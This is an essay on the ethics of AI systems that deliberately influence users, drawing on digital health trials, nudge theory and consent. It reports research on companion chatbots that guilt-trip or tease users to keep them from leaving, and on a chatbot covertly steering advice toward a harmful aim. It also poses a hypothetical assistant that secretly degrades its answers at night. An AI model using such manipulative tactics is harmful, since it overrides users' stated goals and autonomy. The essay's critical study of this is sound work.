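# Ethical Norms for AI That Deliberately Shapes User Behavior: Lessons from Digital Health Trials

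## How health apps use learning algorithms to change behavior

Digital health interventions are programs that use phones, wearable sensors and other connected devices to help people look after their health. They remind patients to take medication, suggest a walk after a long spell of sitting, or send a supportive message at a stressful time. Over the past decade, researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning (RL) to choose when to send these messages. RL is a type of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a reward (the number it is designed to increase) after each one, and shifts toward the actions that lead to higher rewards.

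A health app that uses a learning algorithm to change behavior exerts deliberate influence, meaning that people have designed, trained or instructed it to affect what a person does, rather than the effect being a side effect of use. Its makers name the behavior they want to change and test the app on volunteers. Before the app sends its first message, they have to decide what participants must agree to, which outcome the algorithm should try to increase, how much interruption is tolerable and who will monitor the algorithm while it learns.

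### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

Someone trying to quit smoking can open an app and look up a coping technique when a craving comes. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) calls this a "pull" intervention and points out that it works only if the person notices the craving and is motivated to ask for help while it lasts. In a "push" intervention, the system offers support without being asked. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a program that uses current data about a person to decide whether, when and how to offer support. Most research on JITAIs concerns push interventions.

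*Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) divides a JITAI into six parts and illustrates them with an app for people quitting smoking. The distal outcome is the program's long-term goal, in this case seven consecutive days of abstinence by week 12. The proximal outcome is the near-term behavior that a prompt is meant to change, here whether the person used a coping strategy in the past hour. A decision point is a moment when the system chooses whether and how to intervene, and the smoking app has one about every two hours of the waking day. The intervention options at each point are no prompt, a prompt suggesting an easy strategy, or a prompt suggesting a more demanding one. Tailoring variables are the information used to choose among these options, such as the person's reported stress level. The decision rule specifies which option to choose based on that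 information. In this example, the app sends a prompt if stress is high and nothing otherwise.

The app targets the proximal outcome, but the person presumably signed up for the distal one. Designers assume that people who change on the first will also change on the second. If that assumption is wrong, a JITAI can improve the proximal outcome hour by hour without improving the distal one.

*Personalized interventions for behaviour change* (Hsu, Whelan et al., 2024) reviewed 62 just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs). Eighteen targeted tobacco, alcohol or drugs, and others targeted diet, exercise, sexual behavior, gambling and social skills. The review found that researchers use the term JITAI loosely. It counted only programs that respond to a need as it arises, and excluded those that act at pre-planned times. The two trials that matter most here, Oralytics and MiWaves, make their decisions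 at set times of day, so they fit the looser usage better than the review's definition.

### How a micro-randomized trial differs from an ordinary one

A rule such as "prompt when stress is high" is a guess until somebody tests it. The ordinary randomized controlled trial, the standard method for testing treatments, is poorly suited to such rules. Researchers assign each participant once, to the treatment or to a comparison group, and compare the groups afterward. The result shows whether the package worked on average, but gives little information about which component helped, at what time of day, or whether the messages became less effective after a few weeks.

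Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomized trial (MRT) to fill that gap. In an MRT, researchers randomize each participant at every decision point to receive a prompt or not, then measure the proximal outcome soon afterward. Their example was HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk. It had five decision points a day, from the morning commute to the hours after dinner. At each one, the app had a 40% chance of sending a suggestion, or two a day on average. Over six weeks, that makes 210 randomizations per person.

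Because each person randomly gets the suggestion at some times and not at others, researchers can compare people with themselves as well as with one another, so they need far fewer participants. According to the UK government's guide *Micro-randomised trial* (2021), the 37 people who stayed in one HeartSteps trial produced 8,274 decision points. Repeated randomization also lets researchers detect habituation, the weakening of a person's response after many prompts, because they can estimate the effect of a prompt in the first week and again in the last.

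Zhang and colleagues explain that researchers running an MRT may randomize only at moments when every option is appropriate on ethical, clinical and practical grounds; the smoking study skipped moments when the participant was driving or had switched on the phone's privacy mode. An MRT helps researchers tune a program but cannot show that the whole program improves anyone's health, so they usually follow it with an ordinary randomized trial. The Oralytics MRT, for example, ended in July 2024, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomized controlled trial is now under way.

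### Two trials: Oralytics and MiWaves

Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well twice a day. The team recruited patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors and a wireless connection, and had them install an app (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). MiWaves tries to help young adults cut down on cannabis. In the design described by Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, participants report their cannabis use in a morning and an evening check-in. After each check-in, the algorithm chooses whether to send a message with a suggestion, such as a way to manage a bad mood or an activity that does not involve cannabis.

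| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 dental patients | 122 people aged 18 to 25 |
| Trial dates | September 2023 to July 2024 | March to May 2024 |
| Time in the trial | 70 days each | 30 days each |
| Decision points | 2 a day, 140 per person | 2 a day, 60 per person |
| Proximal outcome | Quality of brushing, in seconds | Engagement with the app and its suggestions |
| Updates to the model | Weekly | Daily |
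| Use of other people's data | One model shared by everyone | Shared model with individual adjustments |

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) notes that both were one-arm trials. Every participant received the app, and the trials randomized only whether a prompt came at a given decision point.

Oralytics and MiWaves use different proximal outcomes. Oralytics measures brushing directly, through the toothbrush, while MiWaves measures how much people use the app and its suggestions, on the assumption that people who engage more will use less cannabis.

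Designers also have to choose when the app sends prompts, and this is easy to get wrong. Oralytics participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the app delivered any prompt at or shortly before those times for all 70 days, even though people's routines changed. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6% of the half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came first. Their newer version of the system re-estimates each person's brushing time as data come in.

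### State, action, reward, update

A learning algorithm revises the decision rule of a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) while people are using the app. According to *Key Concepts in Online Learning and Decision Making for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions*, a fixed rule becomes outdated because the next group of users differs from the last or because society changes, as it did after the pandemic.

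The simplest form of RL that suits the task is the contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit." A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may pay better. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets a clue before each pull, and the best machine may depend on the clue.

In a health app, the clue is the state, a short summary of the person's situation. Oralytics used the time of day, the person's brushing and the number of prompts over the past week, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. MiWaves used whether recent engagement was high or low, whether it was morning or evening, and whether the person had reported cannabis use in the latest check-in, giving eight possible states. The action in both trials was to send a prompt or send nothing. The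 reward is a score that the algorithm computes from the proximal outcome. At fixed intervals, the algorithm runs an update, using all the states, actions and rewards so far to re-estimate how much reward to expect from each action in each state. Oralytics ran its update on Sunday mornings and MiWaves every day at 4 a.m.

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a feedback loop. Past data shape the next decision, the decision affects what the person does, and what the person does becomes new data. A small fault can therefore spread, because a mistaken decision changes the data used for later ones.

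A bandit algorithm treats each decision separately, while a fuller RL system would also account for how today's prompt affects the way a person responds to later ones. The Oralytics team approximated this by including an estimate of a prompt's later effects in the reward. Because 140 decision points is very little data from which to learn about one person, they kept the algorithm simple and pooled everyone's data into a single model. MiWaves used a model that estimates what participants have in common and then adjusts for each individual. Its designers kept the model linear partly so that experts on cannabis use could understand it and raise objections.

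Pooling participants' data raises an ethical issue that is easy to miss. Whether a participant gets a prompt this evening depends partly on how strangers responded to theirs last week, and the participant's response will affect which prompts later participants get.

### From uncertainty to a probability

Both trials use a version of Thompson sampling to choose actions. The choice at each decision point depends on the advantage of prompting, which is the expected reward with a prompt minus the expected reward without one, given the person's current state. If the advantage is positive, a prompt helps. Because the advantage is uncertain, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the values that are plausible given the data so far.

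Thompson sampling draws one value at random from this distribution and sends the prompt if the value is above zero. It follows that the chance of a prompt equals the probability, on current evidence, that a prompt would help:

probability of sending = P(advantage > 0, given the data so far)

Suppose that early in a trial the plausible values for a prompt's effect spread evenly on both sides of zero. The app then decides whether to send a prompt by a coin flip, which is a sensible way to gather evidence. If after some weeks nine-tenths of the distribution lies above zero for people who have brushed badly and had few prompts, the app prompts those people nine times in ten. If only a twentieth lies above zero for people who already brush well, it prompts them one time in twenty. The algorithm experiments less as its uncertainty shrinks, so no one has to tell it when to stop.

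Neither trial used this pure form. Both teams replaced the hard cut at zero with a smooth S-shaped curve, which makes the probabilities less likely to swing about if somebody repeats the trial. The algorithm reads a probability off the curve for each plausible value of the advantage and takes the average. For an advantage of x, the MiWaves curve gives

0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5e^(−21.053x))

An advantage of zero yields a probability of 0.3. An advantage of 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 3, yields about 0.57. The probability always stays between 0.2 and 0.8.

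Those limits set this kind of trial apart from a finished product. However strong the evidence that a prompt is useless in some situation, a MiWaves participant in that situation still has at least a one-in-five chance of getting it, and a participant whom a prompt would clearly help has at least a one-in-five chance of missing it. The researchers need moments with and without prompts to estimate the effect of prompting. Participants therefore bear a small burden to produce knowledge that will mostly benefit other people.

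### The rules for research on people

Research ethics exists to govern that bargain. In the United States, it usually starts from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to decide for themselves, which in practice means getting informed consent, and to protect those whose ability to decide is limited. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm, maximize likely benefits, and minimize risks. Justice requires them to share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that one group does not bear the risks for another's benefit.

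An institutional review board (IRB) applies these principles to particular studies. This committee must approve research on people before it starts and can stop it once it is under way. Under US federal rules, it has at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. It reviews the study plan, risks, recruitment and consent form, and researchers must submit proposed changes to it. UCLA's IRB approved the Oralytics protocol and its consent procedures. Because the trial had funding from the US National Institutes of Health, the team also had to publicly register the intervention, including its learning algorithm, in advance.

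These methods were developed for programs with a declared behavioral goal. People who join Oralytics know that the app is about toothbrushing and that the program will end after 70 days, and a committee has reviewed the plan. A general AI assistant, meaning a conversational AI system that a company offers for many purposes rather than for one behavioral goal, can also shape habits. People may ask it every day about food, sleep, exercise, study or money, and its maker may train it in ways that affect what they do next, including how often they return to it. But these users have not joined a trial, and there is no protocol that specifies which habits are being shaped. It is an open question how many of the protections researchers developed for a toothbrushing app could bind such an assistant, and how many depend on conditions that only a trial provides.

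## When deliberate influence is acceptable: persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Whether an AI assistant should have the protections used in a toothbrushing trial depends partly on what they protect people from. The usual worry is that some influence amounts to manipulation. Influence alone cannot be the danger, because teachers and doctors change what people do all the time, and someone who installs Oralytics wants the app to have an effect. But people use the word "manipulation" for everything from flattery to fraud, and philosophers have only partly succeeded in defining it precisely.

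### Four kinds of influence

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, proposed an early set of ethical rules for designers. They define persuasion broadly, as an intentional effort to change attitudes or behavior, which would cover an argument, an advertisement and every prompt in a health app. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use the word more narrowly to mean trying to influence someone by offering reasons the person can evaluate. The narrower sense is more useful here because hardly anyone objects to that kind of influence.

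The term "nudge" comes from a 2008 book of that name by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is an intentional change to the setting in which someone decides, meant to influence the decision while leaving every option open. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives reminders, warnings, appeals to social norms and default rules as examples, so most prompts from a health app are nudges.

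Susser and colleagues define coercion as constraining someone's options so that the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

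| Kind of influence | What the influencer does | Example from dental care |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Offers reasons the person can weigh | A message explaining how plaque harms gums |
| Nudge | Changes the setting of the decision and leaves the options open | A reminder just before the usual brushing time |
| Coercion | Removes every reasonable alternative | An insurer that cancels coverage if the toothbrush records too little brushing |
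| Manipulation | Covertly exploits a weakness in how the person decides | An app that secretly times its sales offers for moments when the user feels insecure |

The last two examples are invented. The categories overlap. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation, since planting a false belief influences someone covertly, and they think some nudges are manipulative too. A nutrition label openly helps people make a more informed choice, but putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside the customers' awareness and relies on a bias. Susser and colleagues add that the cafeteria's nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

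AI systems complicate these definitions because they may manipulate people even when nobody meant them to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and finds problems with each.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. An analyst can check for this incentive by diagramming causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. The Oralytics algorithm has such a path, since a prompt can change brushing and brushing determines the reward. The app is meant to change brushing, so an incentive to influence people is not enough to make a system manipulative. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with software that orders math exercises to help students learn, because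 the software would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe.

A system has intent, in their usage, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is also hard to assess, because most people know little about how any AI system works, and it is unclear which parts they would have to understand for the influence not to be covert. Identifying harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judging which changes in a person are bad.

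Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. This definition of coercion is looser than the one in the table, and the difference matters for the chatbots discussed below.

### An argument for acceptable influence

The most common defense of health apps is that even deliberate and effective influence is acceptable if the app serves a goal the person holds and uses methods its designers could disclose to that person. Dinklo, Schermer and colleagues (2025), in *Creating a Basic Ethical Framework for Digital Lifestyle Interventions*, reviewed 16 articles on the ethics of health promotion and found both the idea that a program should help people reach goals that fit their own values and the idea that it should be open about its goal and method.

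The first premise is close to Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, that they should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The second goes back at least to Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, who wrote that designers of persuasive technology should disclose their motivations, methods and intended outcomes. They allowed an exception where disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal, but most designers believe their goals are ethical, so many could claim it.

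Both premises look obvious for a toothbrushing app, and both run into trouble elsewhere.

### Goals that the influence itself creates

The phrase "as judged by themselves" does not specify when people do the judging. Sunstein sorts the cases into three groups. In the easiest, the person already has a clear goal. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad to get them. In the second group, people struggle with self-control and know it, like a smoker who wishes he had never started and quits because of the graphic pictures on the packet.

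The third group is the hard one because the nudge produces the preference by which people judge it. Thomas, for example, is unsure about a risky operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is content either way, so either nudge makes him better off as judged by himself. Sunstein concedes that in such cases the test rules out only the results people dislike, and that someone must then examine people's welfare directly or find out what informed, active choosers tend to pick.

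Sunstein was replying to a more damaging criticism from Sugden (2016). *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes the phrase refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Nobody can observe such choices, so an expert who thinks that people should eat less fat can credit them with a hidden wish to do so, even if, like Sugden's imaginary Bill, they have believed for years that their diet is sensible. At other times the phrase refers to a judgment that people acknowledge but act against. For example, when Thaler's dinner guests were eating too many cashews, he removed the bowl and they thanked him. The second meaning gives the test real content, but it covers far fewer cases.

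Sunstein answered that the test was never meant to avoid paternalism. He accepts paternalism about means, comparing a nudge to a GPS device that picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had an issue with self-control. This supports his case less than it seems to, since someone can admit to overeating without wanting a particular company to do something about it. In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, Sugden (2017) stood by the original claim. In a passage quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he points out the awkward consequence that any nudge that changes Thomas's decision counts as having made Thomas better off.

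Sugden seems right that only the acknowledged kind of goal can support the argument. The problem is worse for a system that talks to someone every day than for a doctor who sees Thomas once, because the system has many more chances to change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly. For example, a social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month, then ask afterward whether they approve of how their habits changed. The first answer is more valuable because the system has had less opportunity to shape it. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have a conflict of interest, since some users will say they want to spend less time on the product.

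### People who want two things at once

The first premise also assumes that a person has one goal for the system to serve. Sunstein describes Joan, a student who enjoys drinking but worries about her grades and health and says she would like to cut down. When her university tells students that most of them drink very little, she cuts down and is glad she did. Thaler and Sunstein think of such a person as both a planner and a doer, and the nudge helps the planner. This is fair in Joan's case because she has said she wants to drink less.

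Many people have wishes that conflict. Someone may want to finish a novel and also want to sleep, and neither wish is a weakness that the other should overrule. Lindgren, Lindvall and Richter-Sundberg (2025), in *Responsible design of an AI system for health behavior change*, describe an attempt to design for such conflicts. Their team in Sweden worked with nine experts and six prospective users on a digital coach for preventing heart disease, which was explicitly meant to handle conflicting motives within one person. They asked the users to reflect on how they would set goals and when they would want to reconsider them. They concluded that the relationship between the users and the organization behind an app determines which values end up in it, so an organization with its own stake is poorly placed to decide between a user's two wishes.

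People who join Oralytics have also indicated that they want to improve their brushing, whereas someone who opens a general AI assistant to fix a spreadsheet hasn't indicated that they want to change any habit.

### Techniques that weaken once explained

Designers have a reason to hide an influence that works only on people who do not understand it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of disclosure by having 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. For some participants, the screen labeled manipulative tactics as they appeared in the chatbot's messages, explained how each tactic might influence the participant and named the hidden incentive behind it. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of participants who saw no labels.

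Most of this chatbot's influence evidently depended on people not knowing what it was doing. This does not show that every technique stops working once someone explains it. The labels revealed both the tactic and the bad motive behind it, so participants may have discounted the adviser more than the technique. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure failed to protect people. Some recognized the manipulation and went along with it, and others felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

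Disclosure can also weaken a technique for an innocent reason. A notification that withholds a fact to arouse curiosity stops working if it also reveals the fact. The designer can still explain beforehand that the app will send teasers and why, without spoiling each one. It is therefore better for the second premise to require that the person would still want the designer to use the method after hearing an honest account of it. This is stricter than the exception that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allow. A designer who expects people to object to the method may not use that as a reason to hide it, however good the goal. How to give this account and record the person's agreement is a matter for consent procedures.

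### Gifts and charity in Oralytics

Oralytics is a mild test case. According to Trella and colleagues, its prompts draw on three ideas from health psychology: curiosity, reciprocity and "reciprocity by proxy". Reciprocity is the tendency to return a favor, and in reciprocity by proxy, someone else the person cares about receives the favor. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes the messages planned for the trial. Some were about winning a gift for oneself, some were about winning one for a favorite charity, and others gave educational information or feedback on past brushing.

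A feeling of obligation is not a reason to brush in the way that gum disease is. It can push people to do things they would not choose on reflection, such as buying a product because they accepted a free sample. A critic could say that the charity messages exploit this weakness, and that someone who skips brushing one evening might feel guilty about letting down a good cause, which has nothing to do with dental health.

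The prompts nevertheless satisfy both premises. Participants chose to join an app about brushing, so the goal was theirs. The gift and its purpose were visible, and few participants would likely feel cheated if they learned that the designers chose gifts because people tend to return favors. A prize is also an ordinary incentive, which a person can weigh and ignore. The algorithm only chose whether to send a message, so it could not learn to write more guilt-inducing ones, and the designers could have listed every technique for anyone who asked.

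Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe a fictional product that uses reciprocity unacceptably. "My Secret Pal" is a doll that tells children its secrets. The children tell it theirs in return, and their parents later search the record. The doll serves the parents' goal, and its method would stop working as soon as a child understood it. The toothbrushing gifts also rely on reciprocity, so a list of forbidden techniques would either ban them or permit the doll.

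### Companion chatbots at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real chats. The share was above half among some of the longest conversations.

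The team then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies per app and coded each by hand. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative by their criteria, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies. One app is weak evidence about business models, but it shows that a companion chatbot can respond to a farewell without manipulating the user.

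To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| The chatbot needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
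| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user owes the chatbot an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write more under all five tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

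The experiment is limited as a guide to the ethics because participants said goodbye on instruction, at the end of a paid session with a chatbot they had just met. Their wish to leave came partly from the instructions. People attached to a companion of several months might respond quite differently, and some might even want it to protest. Still, participants in these studies reacted fairly clearly against the manipulative replies, which in a final experiment made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

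These farewells fail the first premise, since the user has just stated a goal and the reply works against it, and they probably fail the second. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a 2026 webinar announcement about the same research, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent.

It is hard to say which definition of manipulation these farewells meet. A chatbot that announces it is grabbing someone's arm is not being covert. Susser and colleagues would say that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence, which seems strained here. Carroll and colleagues would have to call the unwelcome replies coercion, although a button for ending the conversation was on the screen throughout. Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure short of coercion, or as influence that bypasses reason, and either definition fits better.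 *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues for treating covertness as a useful but imperfect proxy for manipulation, and it seems to fail for these farewells.

The audit also does not establish whether the influence was deliberate. It shows how often the replies occur, but not whether engineers asked for them or the models copied them from human writing or learned them from users' responses. The last possibility relates to the choice of reward.

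### Earlier bedtimes that nobody asked for

Suppose that a company instructs its general AI assistant to encourage people to go to bed earlier, because sleep is good for them. The assistant does this with a user who is debugging code at one in the morning and has never mentioned sleep. Unlike the first two cases, this hypothetical one involves a beneficial influence toward a goal that the person has not expressed.

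Much depends on how the assistant encourages the user to stop for the night. If it mentions the late hour once and offers to save the work for tomorrow, it gives the user a reason to stop that they can accept or reject. Few people would want a rule against that. If it mentions the hour every night, or praises the user for logging off early, the company is running a behavior-change program. If it gives slower and duller answers after midnight so that the user loses interest, it is manipulating the user in the sense Susser and colleagues define, though for the user's own good.

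If the company assumes that the user wants to sleep better because nearly everyone does, it is inferring a person's goal from an expert's view of what is healthy, which Sugden objected to. The user may work nights, or may have chosen to finish the project this week and sleep later. Gratitude afterward would not settle the matter either, since Thomas was grateful in both worlds. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots, separates changes that a user requests from changes that a system makes on its own initiative, because the division of control affects both autonomy and the potential for manipulation. The bedtime program is the second kind, but the company could easily change that by having the assistant ask whether the user would like help with sleep. Until the user agrees, the single open remark seems about as far as the assistant should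 go.

The motive matters too. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine three people who urge a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants to improve the stranger's life, another wants revenue for the family farm, and the third hopes the stranger will bite into something rotten. A company that encourages users to go to bed early because its computers are overloaded at midnight is, like the second person, acting in its own interest. The advice may still be good, but users would want to know why the company is giving it.

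### Whether manipulation is wrong in itself

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm because it takes away people's authorship of their own decisions, even when the result is good for them. They allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm. On the rival view, whether influence is acceptable depends on whose interests it serves. Sunstein comes close to this view by treating welfare as the ultimate standard and people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of it. Under some definitions, influence is manipulation only if the manipulator benefits, so hidden influence purely for the target's good would not count.

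The two views agree about gifts for brushing and about chatbots that keep people from leaving, but they differ on the assistant that secretly becomes dull after midnight. If the user sleeps better and never finds out, someone who cares only about the user's interests would have little objection, while Susser and colleagues would say the company has wronged the user.

Even on the first of these views, the secrecy is unwise, because the company has guessed what is good for millions of people and will be wrong about some of them. A night-shift nurse who gets poor answers at one in the morning and does not know why cannot ask the company to stop.

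## Consent to being influenced

A company that wants its users to go to bed earlier could ask them first, which would avoid pushing an early bedtime on a nurse who works nights. But consent to help with sleep would not necessarily cover the methods the company uses or how it tests them. The nurse might want to sleep better but find it patronizing to be praised for logging off. Or the nurse might enjoy the praise but object on learning that the company withholds it on random nights to measure whether it works.

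### Four things to agree to

Someone who joins a program like Oralytics agrees to a goal, certain techniques, repeated randomization, and an algorithm that learns from their responses. The right-hand column of the table comes from Shetty (2022), *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, which the Oralytics team posted in a public trial registry before recruiting began.

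| What the person agrees to | What they need to know | In Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Which behavior the program tries to change | Brushing more often, for longer and over more of the mouth |
| The techniques | How the messages are meant to work on them | Gifts of reward points, donations to a charity the person selects, and messages that arouse curiosity |
| The randomization | That chance helps decide whether a message comes | A random draw every morning and every evening |
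| The learning | That their behavior changes what the program does next | Prompts become likelier after signs that they help and rarer after signs that they do not |

A person can accept some parts of a trial and refuse others. Someone may want cleaner teeth but resent the charity messages. Someone else may like every message but feel cheated on learning that one was withheld at random on a bad evening.

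Consent to data collection does not cover being influenced. People who let a toothbrush record their brushing have agreed to be observed, which could go on for years without a single prompt. Dinklo and colleagues found that the ethics literature calls for informed consent before any program tries to influence someone's lifestyle. When it discusses digital tools, however, the literature they reviewed focuses more narrowly on data: people may know that they are sharing some, but not how much or for how long.

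Trials differ in whether they require participants to want the behavior change being promoted. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, list the entry requirements for Oralytics and MiWaves. Oralytics required people to be willing to consent to ten weeks of passive data collection, but it didn't require them to want to brush better, so the team had to infer that from their joining. MiWaves required some motivation to reduce or stop using cannabis, defined as at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

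Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, were stricter. They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach for physical activity that expressed different amounts of empathy, and had each participant use all three over six weeks. They argue that people should want and consent to this kind of nudging before it starts. They therefore used a screening survey about current activity and intentions to admit only people who were inactive but thinking of becoming more active, or who exercised irregularly. Of the 106 people who started the survey, 33 enrolled, and 13 stayed long enough and filled in enough forms for the researchers to analyze their data.

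A score of 1 out of 10 is weak evidence that someone has a goal. But many people who use cannabis several times a week probably have mixed feelings about it, and requiring a higher score would exclude some of those the program could help. Someone with mixed feelings can reasonably agree to messages that help them think about cutting down, though it is less clear that they have agreed to be pressured.

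### Authorization and paperwork

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes autonomous authorization from effective consent. People give autonomous authorization when they understand a proposal, decide without being controlled by someone else, and intentionally permit another person to go ahead. Effective consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on an approved form. Either can occur without the other. For example, a patient can sign a form without reading it, and a man can authorize a friend to nag him about the gym without signing anything.

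Weijer, Goldstein and Taljaard (2017), in *TwiC or treat?*, apply the distinction to a type of study in which researchers follow a large group of patients for years and run several trials within the group. For each trial, they offer a new treatment to some patients, chosen at random, and the rest serve as the comparison group. In one version, all patients agree at the outset to take part in unspecified future trials. Its defenders say that patients have then consented to every element of their participation. Weijer and colleagues reply that the comparison patients never learn what any particular trial is for. Drawing on Kant, they argue that using people in research for the benefit of others is respectful only if those people adopt the study's aims as their own, which they cannot do without being told what they are.

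This requirement may be too strict. Li and colleagues paid participants $60, and a student who joined for the money has surely authorized the study if they knew its purpose and felt free to refuse. The weaker requirement that people know the purpose, and can refuse because of it, is enough to support the objection to blanket consent.

### What nobody knows at enrollment

In an ordinary trial, researchers can tell volunteers their odds of being assigned to each group. For example, the protocol *Mobile Intervention to Address Cannabis Use Disorder Among Black Adults* has researchers tell participants during the consent process that they have an equal chance of being in either group. An adaptive system, however, changes the odds as it runs.

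HeartSteps II, a year-long successor to the walking study described earlier, contains both kinds of randomization. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) explains that each morning the system sends no motivational message with probability 3/7, and sends one of four differently worded types with probability 1/7 each. A consent form could state these odds for the whole year. But for walking suggestions, which may come up to five times a day, an algorithm adjusts the next day's probabilities every night. Someone who tends to walk after suggestions on weekend mornings gets more of them then, and someone who stops responding gets a break. When a participant signs the form, the researchers do not know how many suggestions that person will get later in the year.

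People often agree to a process without knowing how it will unfold, as when they hire a running coach. Their agreement can still be an autonomous authorization if they know what the coach is trying to achieve and roughly what the coach might do. For a learning algorithm, that means knowing the actions it can choose from, the limits on their frequency, the data it learns from and the outcome it is designed to increase. The MiWaves designers could have told participants in one sentence that their chance of getting a message after any check-in would always lie between one in five and four in five. Such consent is far more specific than blanket consent to future trials, because the purpose and the possible actions are fixed and only the frequencies can vary. It also makes clear that researchers need to ask again if they add a technique, widen the limits or change the outcome, since the original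 agreement doesn't cover those changes.

The outcome an algorithm learns from is easy to leave out of a consent explanation. The MiWaves registry entry, *An App to Reduce Cannabis Use Among Emerging Adults*, mentions that the algorithm is based on engagement, but a participant who knows only that the app is about cannabis could easily assume that the algorithm learns which messages reduce cannabis use.

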